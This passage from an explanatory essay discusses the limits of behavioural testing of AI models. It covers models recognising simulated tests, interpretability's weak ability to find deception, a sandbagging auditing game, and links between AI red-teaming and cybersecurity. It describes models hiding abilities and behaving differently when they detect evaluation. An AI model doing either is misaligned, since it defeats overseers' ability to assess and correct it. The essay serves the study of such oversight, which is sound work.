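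Some situations are too dangerous to test. A developer may want to know how a model would act if it controlled real weapons or if no one could switch it off, but creating either situation would create the danger the test is meant to prevent. The developer can simulate the situation instead, but a capable model may recognise the simulation. More trials without failures in ordinary situations do not help, for the reason given earlier with the rule of three.

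Defenders of behavioural testing can point out that people also earn trust through their behaviour, and that an airline does not examine a pilot's brain before letting her fly. The airline can rely on a pilot's behaviour because it knows a great deal about how people act under pressure and can reasonably expect a new pilot to resemble earlier ones. AI developers have much less experience of how a new model will behave outside its tests, and the next model may differ from it a good deal.

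Others doubt that current interpretability, the study of models' internals, can provide the missing assurance. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 essay that it will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools capture only part of what a model computes, so finding no sign of deception does not prove there is none. He thinks neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to be highly reliable alone, and that developers should use interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

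Later experiments mostly support his caution. The tools Donnelly and colleagues tried could not reliably detect a simple kind of recognition. In the sandbagging game, internal measurements also flagged models that were not sandbagging.

That game also provides some of the best evidence for combining methods, because internal measurements detected something that output checks had missed, and further training then restored the hidden abilities.

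Combining behavioural tests with internal tools, like using several red teams, helps only if they miss different faults. If the tests miss 40% of serious faults and the tools miss 60%, together they miss 24% if their misses are independent, and 40% if the tools miss every fault that the tests miss. Nobody has good estimates of this overlap for real models, and auditing games with a variety of planted faults are probably the best way to get them.

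### Is AI red-teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should adopt the rules of engagement, profiles of real attackers and disclosure procedures that cybersecurity has developed over decades, and that cyber red teams should learn how models fail. At present the two groups hardly overlap. In a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, none of the AI papers described agreeing on the terms of a test beforehand, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component.

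According to Sinha and colleagues, opponents hold that AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate centres for reporting AI faults, and they worry that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers will use whatever kind of fault gives them the easiest way in. They also point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if the right controls surround them. This is a strong argument for testing whole products, and Microsoft's discovery of an outdated component in a video service supports it.

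It is less convincing for harms that involve no break-in. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed user, the tester's main difficulty is deciding what a good answer would have been. Gillespie and colleagues' comparison with content moderation fits this case better. Majumdar and colleagues take a position in between. They want AI testers to use cybersecurity's experience, but think it has also narrowed red-teaming to looking for ways to break things, at the expense of asking whether anyone should build the system.

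Cybersecurity has a partial precedent for evaluation awareness. Some malicious software checks whether it is running in an analyst's sandbox and does nothing harmful if it is. Analysts respond by making the sandbox look more like an ordinary computer, much as AI testers try to make their tests more realistic. Analysts can also search the program's code for the check and disable it, which nobody can yet do reliably with a large language model.
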